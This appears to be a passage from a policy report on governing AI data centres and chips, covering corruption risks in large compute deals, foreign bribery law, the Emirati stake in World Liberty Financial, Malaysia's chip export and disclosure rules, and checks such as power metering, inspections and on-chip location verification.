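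Legal scholars at the University of Pretoria developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence for African datasets. Under it, users in developing countries get largely free access, and users elsewhere are asked to share the benefits. Ordinary open licences do not let dataset owners distinguish between a student in Lagos and a company in California.

Enforcement is difficult because a developer that has trained a model on thousands of datasets rarely publishes a full list of them, and outsiders usually can't prove from a model's answers that it learned from a particular archive. An owner can improve its chances of enforcement by giving access only to named users, logging downloads and requiring each user to report which models it has trained on the data.

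## Where corruption enters large deals and how it is checked

Reviews of ownership, chips, land, power and data all end with an official who can approve or refuse, and a developer or its local partner may try to influence that official privately. Corruption is usually defined as the use of public office for private gain. It includes cash bribes, a job for a minister's son, discounted shares in a project company, or a consultancy contract with a firm owned by an official's wife. Large computing projects are exposed to it because they need several valuable decisions quickly, often from officials who have never handled a similar project and have agreed to keep the terms secret.

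### Six decisions and the traces they leave

| Decision | How someone could influence it | Possible trace |
|---|---|---|
| Land allocation | An official records occupied land as vacant, or tips off relatives who buy plots before the announcement | New companies buying land nearby in the preceding months; a price far below that of similar plots |
| Power price and grid connection | The utility gives a discount or an earlier place in the queue after the developer hires an adviser whom an official recommended | A tariff that departs from the published one without reasons; a project that overtakes older applications |
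| Tax relief | A minister exempts a company in which an associate secretly holds shares | An exemption that fits only one company; no estimate of the lost revenue |
| Permits | An inspector takes money to skip a study or ignore a breach | Vague "inspection" or "handling" charges on a broker's invoices |
| Public purchase of computing capacity | Officials write the requirements to suit one bidder, or buy more than ministries need | Conditions that change late in the tender; a single qualified bidder; repeated extensions |
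| Export licence | A foreign buyer invests in a business that belongs to a decision-maker's family | An investment shortly before the decision; staff objections that superiors overrule without written reasons |

Reviewers can use these traces to decide where to ask for documents, but none of them proves corruption. A very quick environmental clearance, like the nine-day one at Tarluvada, can result simply from how the law classifies the building.

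Recent American prosecutions match several rows of the table. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026), Asante Berko, a former investment banker, was convicted in New York in August over a scheme to bribe Ghanaian officials so that a Turkish energy company would win a bid to build and run a power plant. In October the judge upheld the verdict, citing recorded statements by Berko, emails, witnesses and bank records.

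The same month, Charles Finkel, a former executive at the Brazilian subsidiary of a Swiss printing company, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Prosecutors say he took part in paying a senior tax official more than $14 million, in over 70 instalments from Finkel's consulting company to one owned by the official's wife. The official allegedly helped the subsidiary win and keep contracts with Brazil's state mint, including one worth about $1.4 billion that the mint awarded without competition. In a later tender, he allegedly passed on confidential information about a rival and helped manipulate the technical tests.

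Bribes for permits can be much smaller. McBride's *The State Of FCPA Enforcement* describes how the American company Scoular paid Mexican officials more than $400,000 through customs brokers to overlook inspection problems. The brokers billed Scoular for the bribes as "reinspection" charges, and the company avoided more than $6.5 million in fees and costs.

In both cases the payments were small compared with what the company gained, about 1 per cent of the largest contract in the Brazilian case and 6 per cent of the savings in the Mexican one. One per cent of a $1 billion data centre would be $10 million, which could easily pass for legal and consulting fees. An auditor who looks only for large unexplained sums will probably miss it.

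### Indonesia's temporary national data centre

Indonesia has prosecuted officials over a government data centre. While the communications ministry was building a permanent national data centre at Bekasi, near Jakarta, it used temporary ones from 2020, known as PDNS, at a cost of about Rp 958 billion ($59 million). They held data from more than 400 government agencies. In June 2024 a ransomware attack encrypted the data and disrupted immigration and other public services. Prosecutors opened an investigation in March 2025.

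*Jakarta prosecutor arrests ex-communications official in data center graft case* (Janti, 2025) reports the arrest of Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, a former director-general at the communications ministry, for allegedly taking about Rp 11 billion in bribes. Prosecutors alleged that officials dropped tender requirements so that Lintasarta and Docotel could win without meeting security standards, and that the companies used subcontractors that did not meet them either. Investigators also said that the temporary project broke a 2018 presidential regulation requiring permanent facilities.

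The Jakarta Corruption Court convicted Semuel and four others on 10 March 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Former Indonesian communications ministry officials jailed in data centre graft case*, the judges found that officials had removed requirements so that Lintasarta could win, although the company did not meet the international standard in the original tender. Semuel and a manager from each company received six years in prison. Bambang Dwi Anggono, a director under Semuel, received nine years, and the procurement officer received five. Prosecutors and defendants said they would consider whether to appeal.

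The judges also found that in 2020 the officials threatened Lintasarta with losing the 2021 contract, although it had already invested Rp 40 billion in equipment. Its general manager had to hand over Rp 3 billion to keep the contract. The company was open to the same threat at each renewal. A longer contract with published renewal criteria would have given officials less to threaten it with, though it would also have made a bad supplier harder to remove.

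Government auditors put the state's loss at Rp 140.8 billion, about 15 per cent of the project's cost. The court ordered Semuel to repay Rp 6.5 billion, of which he had already returned Rp 6 billion (Okezone's *Kasus Korupsi PDNS, Eks Dirjen Aptika Kemkominfo Divonis 6 Tahun Penjara* (2026)), and Bambang to repay Rp 1.5 billion. These sums total less than 6 per cent of the loss. All five defendants were individuals, although the judges found that the company had gained the money. The reported findings concern the tender, so they do not establish that dropping the standard let the attackers in.

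An audited loss does not prove corruption by itself. A different panel in the same court sentenced Nadiem Makarim, a former education minister, to ten years in 2026 over the purchase of Chromebook laptops for schools. Viet Nam News' *Indonesia former education minister gets 10 years in prison* reports that the judges found a loss of Rp 1.57 trillion, partly because many schools had no internet access. One of the five judges dissented, seeing no convincing evidence that Nadiem was corrupt. *Court cuts Nadiem's sentence but he seeks another appeal* (Hanung, 2026) reports that an appeals court later reduced the sentence and that he is appealing again. Courts that punish officials for a poor purchase as if it were a bribe may discourage honest officials from approving purchases. The evidence of corruption is stronger in the data-centre case because the judges also found that money had changed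 hands.

### The checks, in order

A reviewer can start with beneficial ownership records, in which many countries require companies to report anyone who owns more than 25 per cent of them. If a minister's brother owns 40 per cent of a holding company that owns half of the company selling the site to the developer, his indirect stake is 20 per cent, so the records may not name him.

0.40 × 0.50 = 20 per cent

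Based on his shares alone, the brother would not appear on a register with a 25 per cent threshold, but he would appear on Kenya's, where the threshold is 10 per cent, or Nigeria's, where it is 5. Companies usually report their own owners, so the reviewer should compare the register with bank records and shareholder agreements, and ask about loans or options that someone could later convert into shares. Public access also varies. The EU's highest court ended general public access to member states' registers in 2022, so journalists and campaigners had to show a legitimate interest to see them.

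The next step is to compare the owners with the officials who will decide on the project. Banks screen for "politically exposed persons", meaning people in prominent public positions, and for their relatives and close associates. Commercial databases cover ministers better than the provincial land officer or the utility's head of connections, who may matter more here. The reviewer therefore needs a list of every official whose signature the project needs, with their declared assets and family members. In the Brazilian case, this comparison could have linked the consulting company to the official through his wife. It would not find a front man with no known connection to the official.

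**Checks on agents** concern what an intermediary does for its fee. Foreign developers have good reasons to hire local lawyers, surveyors and planning consultants. The warning signs are an agent recommended by an official, a fee that depends on obtaining a permit, a bank account in a third country, or an invoice that describes no work. A developer can limit the risk by paying for recorded hours and keeping the right to inspect the agent's books. Scoular's brokers attributed their charges to reinspections, so somebody would have had to ask whether those took place.

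Competitive tendering gives losing bidders a reason to complain, but it did not protect Indonesia. A reviewer has to read each version of the tender conditions and ask who requested every change. Many data-centre projects are never put out to tender, because the developer proposes the site and the government negotiates only with that developer. A government can still publish the land price, power tariff and tax terms it would offer any project of the same size, so a special concession stands out.

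**Publishing the contract** lets outsiders compare what the state gave with what it received. This could expose a favour bought with a bribe, though not the bribe itself. Kenyans cannot make this comparison for the capacity guarantee Microsoft sought. Companies object that rivals would learn their prices. Oil and mining companies made the same objection, but the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative, a voluntary scheme with more than 50 member countries, has since 2021 required its members to disclose new contracts. No comparable scheme covers data centres.

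An **audit** is the last check and usually comes after the money has been paid out. In Indonesia, prosecutors started investigating five years after the first award, and only after the ransomware attack drew attention to the project. Public auditors can examine a ministry's accounts, but they may have no right to see a private project company's. The host state needs to include that right in the land, power or purchase contract and extend it to the main subcontractors.

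### Who prosecutes bribery abroad

A government may be reluctant to prosecute its own minister for taking a bribe over a project it still supports. Foreign bribery laws let another country prosecute the company that paid the bribe.

The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of 1977 prohibits paying, offering or promising anything of value to a foreign official to win or keep business. It covers American companies and citizens, companies listed in the United States, and anyone who takes part in a bribery scheme while on American territory. A company also violates the Act if it pays an agent while aware of a high probability that the money will reach an official. Listed companies must keep accurate accounts, so recording a bribe as a consultancy fee can be an offence even if prosecutors cannot prove the bribe. An American firm in Lintasarta's position could not defend itself by saying that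 it would otherwise have lost the contract.

The law remains in force, but in February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to pause new investigations under it, arguing that aggressive enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. Under guidelines from June 2025, prosecutors are to prioritize cases involving cartels, harm to identifiable American companies, national security, or serious misconduct such as large bribes and concealment. McBride counts one corporate case dated 2026 on the department's enforcement page. It is against Scoular, whose bribes partly benefited people linked to cartels. The department has continued to prosecute individuals, such as Berko and Finkel.

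The guidelines' focus on harm to American companies could lead prosecutors to prioritise a case in which an American developer lost a data-centre site because a foreign rival had bribed a minister. Prosecutors could give lower priority to an American developer that paid a bribe for a site no American rival wanted, unless the bribe was large or they saw a threat to national security.

Companies that report themselves can often avoid prosecution. National Law Review's *DOJ Corporate Fraud Enforcement* (2026) describes a March 2026 US Justice Department policy that offers companies a clear way to avoid it if they disclose misconduct, cooperate and put things right. That month the department declined to prosecute Balt, a French medical device company. Scoular, which had not reported itself, agreed to pay more than $10 million. But a company that expects few investigations has less reason to come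 forward. The usual time limit for prosecuting a bribe is five years, and prosecutors can sometimes extend it, so a payment made in 2026 could still lead to charges under the next president.

The FCPA's bribery ban does not apply to the official who takes the money. Congress filled that gap in December 2023 with the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act, which lets the United States charge a foreign official who demands or accepts a bribe from an American company. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement Of The Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) reports that the first case became public in November 2026. Prosecutors accuse a former Honduran consul general in Atlanta of taking bribes from a Tennessee company that wanted appointments for its clients. American authorities could easily arrest her, but a minister who stays in his own country would be much harder to bring to court.

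Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 is stricter on companies than America's Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA). A company commits an offence if someone working for it bribes anyone to win it business, unless the company can show it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The offence covers foreign companies that do part of their business in the United Kingdom, wherever the bribe took place. Unlike the FCPA, the act makes no exception for small payments to speed up routine work. Ministers are considering new incentives for people who report suspected bribery.

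Most laws against foreign bribery outside the United States follow from the anti-bribery convention that members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and other countries signed in 1997. The convention requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime. The parties review one another's enforcement but cannot impose penalties. Article 5 says that investigations must not be influenced by national economic interest, relations with another state or the identity of the people involved. An American policy that ranks cases partly by harm to American companies is hard to reconcile with that article. China, India and the United Arab Emirates had not joined the convention by 2025, so a host state cannot assume that an investor's home country will act.

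### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

All these laws were written mainly to stop companies from bribing officials in the countries where they want to build. The most prominent controversy over AI chips instead involved an Emirati investor and decisions by American officials.

Members of the Trump and Witkoff families launched the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024. Steve Witkoff is President Trump's envoy to the Middle East. On 31 January 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that an investment firm linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan had agreed on 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49 per cent of the company for $500 million. Sheikh Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, and he chairs G42 and the investment company MGX.

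*UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company* (Jaramillo, 2026) summarises the Journal's account. Eric Trump, the president's son, signed the agreement. The buyers paid half the price up front, with $187 million going to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to Witkoff family entities. Two senior officers of companies that Sheikh Tahnoon backs joined the board. A letter from House Oversight Democrats (2026) identifies them as G42's chief executive and general counsel.

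In May 2025 MGX said it would use a digital token issued by World Liberty to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance. Later that month the American and Emirati governments concluded their AI agreement. Reports at the time said the UAE could receive up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, about 100,000 of them for G42. House Democrats call this an approval to export 500,000 chips in their letter, but the agreement was a framework and the chips still needed licences. In November 2025 the administration authorised 35,000 chips for G42, worth more than $1 billion, according to a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026). G42 later joined the list of companies that can receive chips without a licence.

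| Basis | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Statements by the parties and official records | World Liberty sold a stake to the Emirati-backed firm; the US government authorised chips for G42 |
| Corporate documents that the Journal reviewed but the public has not seen | The date, the buyers and the up-front payments |
| Unnamed people | Sheikh Tahnoon was pressing for access to chips; Witkoff received briefings on the G42 talks |
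| Inference | The administration approved the chips because of the investment |

Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 supports part of the Journal's account. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that his companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty, including more than $250 million from selling interests in the business. Family members shared the total. The sale proceeds are large enough to include the reported $187 million.

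World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, confirmed the investment but said neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in it, and called any link to the chip decisions "100% false". The White House said a trust managed by Trump's children holds his assets and there are no conflicts of interest. It also said Witkoff had divested from the company and takes no part in official matters that could affect his finances. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump family crypto firm sold major stake to UAE investment firm* quotes a person close to Witkoff as saying that Witkoff was briefed on the G42 negotiations as envoy but was not involved in them.

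These denials leave open whether Trump, even if he had no part in the sale, knew about it by May 2025, when his administration agreed to the chips. An independent trustee might have kept the buyer's name from him, and a blind trust would normally have one, according to Bruggeman and Brennan (2026), *White House faces questions over UAE royal's investment*. Trump's children control his trust, and one of them reportedly signed the sale.

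Members of Congress have asked for investigations twice. On 11 February 2026, House Democrats asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general, Duane Townsend, to investigate whether the stake had influenced chip licences. On 23 June, five senior Senate Democrats asked the Republican chairmen of their committees to hold hearings with officials testifying under oath. Because the signatories were in the minority, they could not issue subpoenas for their committees. On 25 November, James Walkinshaw, a House Democrat, was still saying that subpoenas and depositions could reveal more about the deal, which suggests the requests had not yet led to an inquiry with those powers.

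A lawsuit filed on 22 October may get further. A shareholder of Circle, which issues a rival digital token, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf. He argues that the $500 million stake and the Binance transaction violated the Foreign Emoluments Clause of the US Constitution, which forbids federal office-holders to accept payments from foreign states without the consent of Congress. Circle says it did not initiate or authorise the suit. The courts may never decide whether the deals violated the clause, because they first have to accept that Circle suffered harm it can sue over. Similar cases from Trump's first term ended without a Supreme Court ruling on what the clause covers.

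### What would show an exchange of favours

American bribery law requires proof that an official sought or accepted something of value in return for being influenced in an official act. The dates alone cannot prove this. The investment came before the chips, which is consistent with a bargain but also with an investor who wanted goodwill without any promise, or who expected the president's company to prosper under an administration that wanted to sell chips abroad anyway. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, a critic of the arrangement, conceded that "maybe the President would have reached the same decision" without the money.

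The Senate letter cites a Reuters report that the November 2025 authorisation covered a Saudi company as well as the Emirati one, and no Saudi stake in World Liberty has come to light. This weakens the argument from timing, but Saudi Arabia is an imperfect comparison because the Trump Organization has licensing deals with a Saudi-linked property developer.

Stronger evidence would connect the two transactions directly. Messages between the buyers and the families might mention chips, or the agreement might have tied the second $250 million to an export decision. Licensing files might show that officials had planned to refuse G42 but reversed their position on White House instructions. The price could also matter, since paying $500 million for 49 per cent values the whole company at about $1.02 billion. An independent valuer could judge whether that was reasonable for a business founded the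 year before, which depends on which income the shares entitled the buyer to receive.

A policy paper from before 16 January 2025 that proposed the same exports would be good evidence that the money did not affect the administration's decision. So would a record showing that career staff supported the licences on security grounds, or that other applicants received the same terms.

In eight questions to the Commerce Department, House Democrats ask for much of this, including who initiated the licences, whether anyone formally objected, and whether career staff or political appointees made the final decisions. The answers would show how the department decided, but not what the families and the buyers said to one another. An inspector general can demand documents from outsiders but generally cannot compel them to testify, so compelling testimony about those conversations would take a congressional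 committee, a prosecutor or a court. The Supreme Court's 2024 ruling would also constrain a prosecutor, because it gave presidents broad immunity for official acts and limited the use of those acts as evidence.

A conflict of interest is easier to establish than a bribe because it depends on officials' financial interests, not their motives. If the reported facts are right, a man whose company needed a decision from the president's administration had bought almost half of the president's family business. A procurement official in the president's position would have to withdraw from the decision even if no favour had changed hands. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to act on matters affecting their own finances, but it exempts the president. Defenders of the exemption argue that a president cannot withdraw from foreign policy because nobody else has the same authority.

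### The weak point may be in the supplier state

Indonesia acted faster than Washington in the two cases here, although people who worry about corruption in AI deals usually look at the host state. Indonesia's ministry had serious problems, but a court there convicted five people within 21 months of the ransomware attack. In Washington, a member of Congress was still speaking of testimony as a future possibility 22 months after the World Liberty sale.

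The stake also stayed out of public view for more than a year, while the United States concluded the chip agreement and authorised the first large delivery to G42. American ownership rules would not have revealed it, because in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their beneficial owners to the government, and those reports would have been confidential anyway. The purchase was a foreign investment in an American business, so CFIUS, the committee that screens such deals, might have had the power to review it, but any filing would have been confidential too.

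Ordinary checks on the chip recipient would also have missed the connection. A licensing officer who asked who controls G42 would have learned about Sheikh Tahnoon, whose role is public, but would have had no reason to ask what he owned in the United States. For large orders, the Commerce Department could require applicants to declare any investment that they or their owners have made in businesses belonging to senior American officials or their families. It could send the declarations to its inspector general and to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees, so that disclosure would not depend on the administration's willingness to publish them.

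A host government has a practical reason to ask the same question of an American developer. If a buyer can invest, without the public knowing, in the family business of the people who grant American licences, such a licence is poor evidence that a project is free of corruption.

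## Checking what is installed and who uses it after approval

Officials who screen an investor, allot land or license chips base their decisions on a developer's plans. The data centre then runs for years, and almost everything inside it can change. The operator adds chips as new halls open and replaces them when faster ones come out, so thousands of used chips go to new buyers. Owners can also rent chips to a new customer without moving them.

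A colocation operator may not notice a change in the hardware or its users, because its tenants own the machines. It knows how much electricity each hall uses, but if a tenant rents its servers to a reseller, the operator may never learn who uses them.

### Malaysia's permit rule

By 12 November 2026 Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating. Malaysiakini reports that trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani wants the government to keep monitoring projects after approval. He said some tenants had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) and then re-exported them.

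Malaysia's trade ministry, MITI, has required a permit for such exports since July 2025. Its *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) is dated 14 July 2025 and took effect at once. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) dates the rule to July 2026, but The Jakarta Post's version of the same article gives July 2025. In July 2026 Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the permit as an export licence still in force, according to the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

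The rule covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it to another country. At least 30 days before shipment, the exporter sends the ministry a form giving the chip's model, quantity and destination and the end user's name and address. The form has no field for who owns the end user. Officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. A permit application must include a re-export licence from the country the chips came from, so Malaysia partly relies on the American decision. It also copied the American performance thresholds, according to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips*. The rule covers any chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and an Nvidia H100 has about 15,800.

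The legal basis is weaker than the announcement suggested. The ministry used a power in the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that concerns weapons of mass destruction. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, exporters must give notice only if they know or suspect that the chips will be used for such weapons. Someone sending chips to an online shop in China would have no reason to suspect that. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to submit the form for every chip above the thresholds, but a court might not convict someone for ignoring a guideline that goes further than the act.

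Malaysia's ministry introduced the permit rule to close gaps while it considered adding US-origin AI chips to its Strategic Items List, according to The Sun's *Malaysia requires permits for US origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*. Exporters need a permit for listed items regardless of how they suspect the items will be used, so listing the chips would remove doubt about whether a permit is required.

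Individuals risk up to ten years in prison for an intentional breach. The maximum fine for a company is RM20 million (about $4.9 million), which would buy about 170 of the chips that the US government authorised for G42, at roughly $29,000 each.

Even an export permit without loopholes would not affect a company that imports chips, installs them and rents them to customers abroad. On 12 November Johari said he could not see what law to use against Speedmatrix, which the US government later blacklisted, if it had bought the chips for its own use in data centres (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026)).

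### The planned disclosure law

Malaysia's digital ministry is drafting a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill, which it expects to bring to Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. The bill would require data centres to disclose who operates them, where they are, how much electricity they use and how many controlled chips they bring in. Digital minister Gobind Singh Deo also wants operators to report breakdowns, because no rule now requires them to report flood damage to a site. Such reports could help officials account for chips that an operator writes off as destroyed.

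Johari has said that the disclosure duty will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls. This limits paperwork but leaves the government without a count of other chips, such as Chinese-made ones, which also use Malaysian power and water. A law that counted only GPUs would also miss Google's own AI processors and similar designs, which the export directive covers.

Information about customers is further behind. In late November Johari told The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, that his ministry did not yet have details from operators about their China-based customers and was still gathering them. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he had told operators on 18 November to comply with the new American rule on who uses the chips. But the ministry had not issued an official notice, because it was still asking Washington to clarify the rule.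 The American deadline for existing services, 17 February 2027, may pass before Malaysia knows which sites the rule affects.

Singapore has moved faster, though with different aims. Its parliament passed a law on 7 October 2026 that requires a licence for every data centre whose computing equipment can draw at least 3 MW. Colocation and cloud data centres of 10 MW or more need a further licence for security and resilience. According to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*, the maximum penalty for most breaches is S$1 million or 10 per cent of the operator's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A penalty tied to turnover is harder for a large company to treat as a business cost than Malaysia's fixed fine. But the licences concern energy use and reliability, and CNA mentions no requirement for operators to disclose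 who rents the chips.

### Records, customers and visits

Customs records show who imported servers, how many and from where, so officials can compare total imports with the number that operators say they have installed. If Malaysian records showed 30,000 imported chips and operators reported 20,000, officials would need an explanation for the other 10,000. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed controls on AI hardware, cites a researcher who used trade data to identify intermediary countries in chip smuggling. But customs officials lose track of a server once it has cleared the border, and their records are only as accurate as the importer's declaration.

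Operators' reports can fill that gap if they include serial numbers, which officials could match against import papers and the manufacturer's sales records. A bare total is much weaker, because an operator can report the right number of chips even if some of those it imported have left and been replaced. According to The Vanguard USA, Johari did not say whether operators would have to give models and serial numbers. Ansari found that rules on computing power in the European Union, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

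Only customer checks give direct evidence of who uses the chips. Cloud companies already record the type of chip each customer rents, the hours used and the power drawn, because they need this for billing. They could use these records to warn a regulator when a customer approaches a set limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 per cent of new business, so some providers must already be sorting customers by nationality.

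These checks work best when the company that bills the customer also knows what the customer does. If customers buy through a reseller, the cloud company's records may show only the reseller. Partly for this reason, but mainly because a customer refused by one provider can go to another, Ansari rates full know-your-customer checks as a near-term possibility rather than something ready now. A central register of refusals would help, but providers would have to share information about customers who may have done nothing wrong.

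A site inspection is the best way to confirm that the chips are in the building. An inspector can check a random sample of servers instead of counting every chip. If an operator declares 1,500 servers of eight chips each and a tenth of the servers are missing, a sample of 29 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing server.

1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

If only 1 per cent were missing, the inspector would need to check about 270 servers for the same chance, which is still possible in a few days. The inspector has to choose the sample and hold a list of serial numbers to check it against. An inspection shows what was there on one day, and the inspector learns little about remote users without also examining the operator's account records.

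Satellite images can cover the outside of every site. They can show whether a building, substation and cooling equipment exist, which would be useful for the 62 Malaysian projects that have approval but are not operating. Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. But the heat does not show whether the building contains AI chips or ordinary web servers, or who owns them.

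Computing spread over many small sites would weaken any check that officials make site by site.

### What an electricity meter can show

Malaysia's plan to collect electricity readings has started a dispute about how much the readings reveal. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* argues that chips' actual power use varies too much and that the method could fail without physical audits. The Vanguard USA quotes Tom's Hardware as calling it "virtually impossible" to work out the number of chips from power use alone.

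Suppose a data centre's meter reads 20 MW. Some of that power runs the cooling and other building systems. Engineers measure this overhead as the ratio of total power to the power that reaches the computers, and 1.3 is a plausible value in a hot climate.

20 MW ÷ 1.3 ≈ 15.4 MW for the computers

If each AI chip, with its share of the server and network, needs between 1.0 and 1.5 kilowatts (kW) at full load, the number of chips is:

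15.4 MW ÷ 1.5 kW ≈ 10,300 chips

15.4 MW ÷ 1.0 kW ≈ 15,400 chips

A power reading of 20 MW is consistent with about 10,000 to 15,000 chips if all of them are running at full power. In practice, some chips sit idle for lack of customers and others run tasks that use only part of their capacity, so it takes more chips to draw the same 20 MW.

| Average power, as a share of full load | Chips at 1.5 kW | Chips at 1.0 kW |
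|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 10,300 | 15,400 |
| 75 per cent | 13,700 | 20,500 |
| 50 per cent | 20,500 | 30,800 |

The highest figure in the table is three times the lowest. The true number could also be below 10,000, because ordinary servers for banks and websites may be using some of the power. Tom's Hardware is therefore right that metering power use cannot replace counting what is installed.

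However, if operators have to declare how many chips they have, the government can use the meter to check whether the declared number is believable. If an operator declared 20,000 chips and the meter stayed near 2 MW for months, about 1.5 MW would reach the computers, or 77 watts per declared chip. An AI server probably uses more than that per chip even when idle. The chips might still be in their boxes or might be somewhere else, and an inspector could find out which.

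The number of chips ordered can also be checked against the size of the site's grid connection before they arrive. A site that can draw only 20 MW has no obvious use for 40,000 chips. MITI's guideline already tells exporters to treat an "unusually high number of chips" for a data centre as a warning sign.

A regulator will miss smaller changes. If 1,000 of 12,000 chips left the building, the reading would fall by roughly 1.3 to 2 MW, and a quiet week could have the same effect. The regulator can narrow the range by using the highest reading over several months, when the chips were probably closest to full load, and by getting the actual overhead factor from the operator. Singapore's new licences will help with the overhead factor because they include requirements on it.

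A power reading also does not show what work the computers are doing. Training a large model tends to produce high, steady power use, but so can a climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based method would misclassify one as the other. Small training runs barely affect the reading. Training the language model BLOOM in 2022 used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kW, which is less than 1 per cent of a 20 MW reading.

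Power readings are therefore worth collecting to decide which sites to inspect. The lack of physical audits is the more serious of Tom's Hardware's two objections, because a suspicious reading is of little use if nobody has the right to enter the building.

### Controls built into chips

Some researchers want the chips themselves to provide the evidence, or to stop working when someone breaks a rule. Ansari rated each of the 20 controls by how close it is to use, relying on published research rather than tests of devices and taking the more cautious rating where sources disagreed.

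The controls Ansari considers ready now are mostly administrative: billing records, analysis of trade data, inspections, coarse power monitoring, reporting duties, refusing service to a customer, and export controls. Software that uses power and network patterns to distinguish AI training from other computing is also ready where the cloud company cooperates. It reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has tested it systematically against customers who try to disguise their work.

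None of these depends on a new feature in the chip. Those that do are further away.

| Control | What it would do | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Location check in software | Confirm roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Counter for calculations | Measure how much work a chip has done | Needs research and development |
| Secure proof of the work | Let a developer prove facts about a training run without revealing the model | Needs research and development |
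| Off-switch | Disable a chip whose licence has run out | Needs research and development |
| Joint approval | Prevent large training runs unless several parties sign for them | Speculative |

The location check is the most promising for a country in Malaysia's position. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Southern China is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a server in Singapore would have to wait at least 13 milliseconds for a reply from a chip there.

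4,000 km there and back ÷ 300,000 km per second ≈ 0.013 seconds

If a chip replied to a server within 3 milliseconds, it would have to be within 450 km of that server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, and the H100 already has a protected area that could run the software. These checks would help test the suspicion that chips have left Malaysia, but they would not reveal that a company in Shanghai was renting a chip that had never left Johor.

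Counting the work a chip does might help with checks on rented chips, if the operator also had to report the customer. The H100 has counters for this, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can get at them. The protected area also cannot yet cover several chips working together, and developers train large models on thousands at once. One estimate is that stronger on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take four more years before enough chips had them. Even if chip companies had begun in 2026, that would be some time between 2031 and 2034. The chips now running in Malaysia's 55 data centres would still lack these controls unless the operators replaced the hardware.

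A host state may have good reasons to reject even a working off-switch. If another government could disable chips by refusing to renew a licence, a hospital or ministry that relied on them could lose its computing in a diplomatic dispute. Ansari considers this objection political rather than technical, and thinks many states would find such power unacceptable. A location check gives the supplier state much less leverage, as long as officials investigate a failed check while the chip keeps working.

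Ansari also argues that governments should aim for chips that show when someone has tampered with them, since no chip can withstand every attack by a well-funded state. Nuclear inspectors similarly put seals on containers. Somebody could break a seal, but the inspectors would notice.

### Confidentiality and inspectors

Most Malaysian operators have promised their customers confidentiality. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that this partly explains why the ministry lacks customer data, and that operators had never had to provide it before. A legal duty to report customer data would solve some of the problem, because confidentiality clauses commonly allow disclosures required by law. Tan recommends a secure reporting channel through which the authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial information.

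The bill must also settle who may see the reports. A Chinese customer may accept Malaysian officials knowing its name but not passing it to Washington. Malaysian companies may worry that a rival will learn how much capacity they rent. The ministry could publish each site's total chips and power and give customers' names only to a small unit bound to secrecy. The law could list when that unit may share a name with a foreign government.

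Inspections require few people. A team of two making one visit a week, including preparation and the report, could make about 45 a year. Visiting Malaysia's 55 operating sites twice a year would take three teams, and visiting all 117 would take six, or 12 inspectors. The government approved RM123.5 billion of data-centre investment between January and September 2026, so it could afford them. It may be harder to hire people who can identify a server model and read a cloud company's account records, since the data centres compete for the same engineers.

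The ministry also has a conflict of interest, because it would receive the disclosures while one of its own agencies courts the investors. Data centres accounted for 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in those nine months, and an inspector who found missing chips would embarrass their own ministry. The teams might be better placed in the digital ministry or the Energy Commission, which already deals with power supply.

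American officials are too few to do this work instead. BIS stations export control officers abroad to check on buyers, but in the mid-2020s it had only about a dozen, and one of them covered South-East Asia and Australia. It may have posted more since. At one visit a week, one officer would need more than a year to visit the operating sites in Malaysia alone. Johari has said that US authorities can always ask his government for confirmation, and that it can tell them which data centres use the chips. But until operators report their customers, Malaysia cannot confirm who is renting the chips.

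## Measuring how concentrated ownership and control have become

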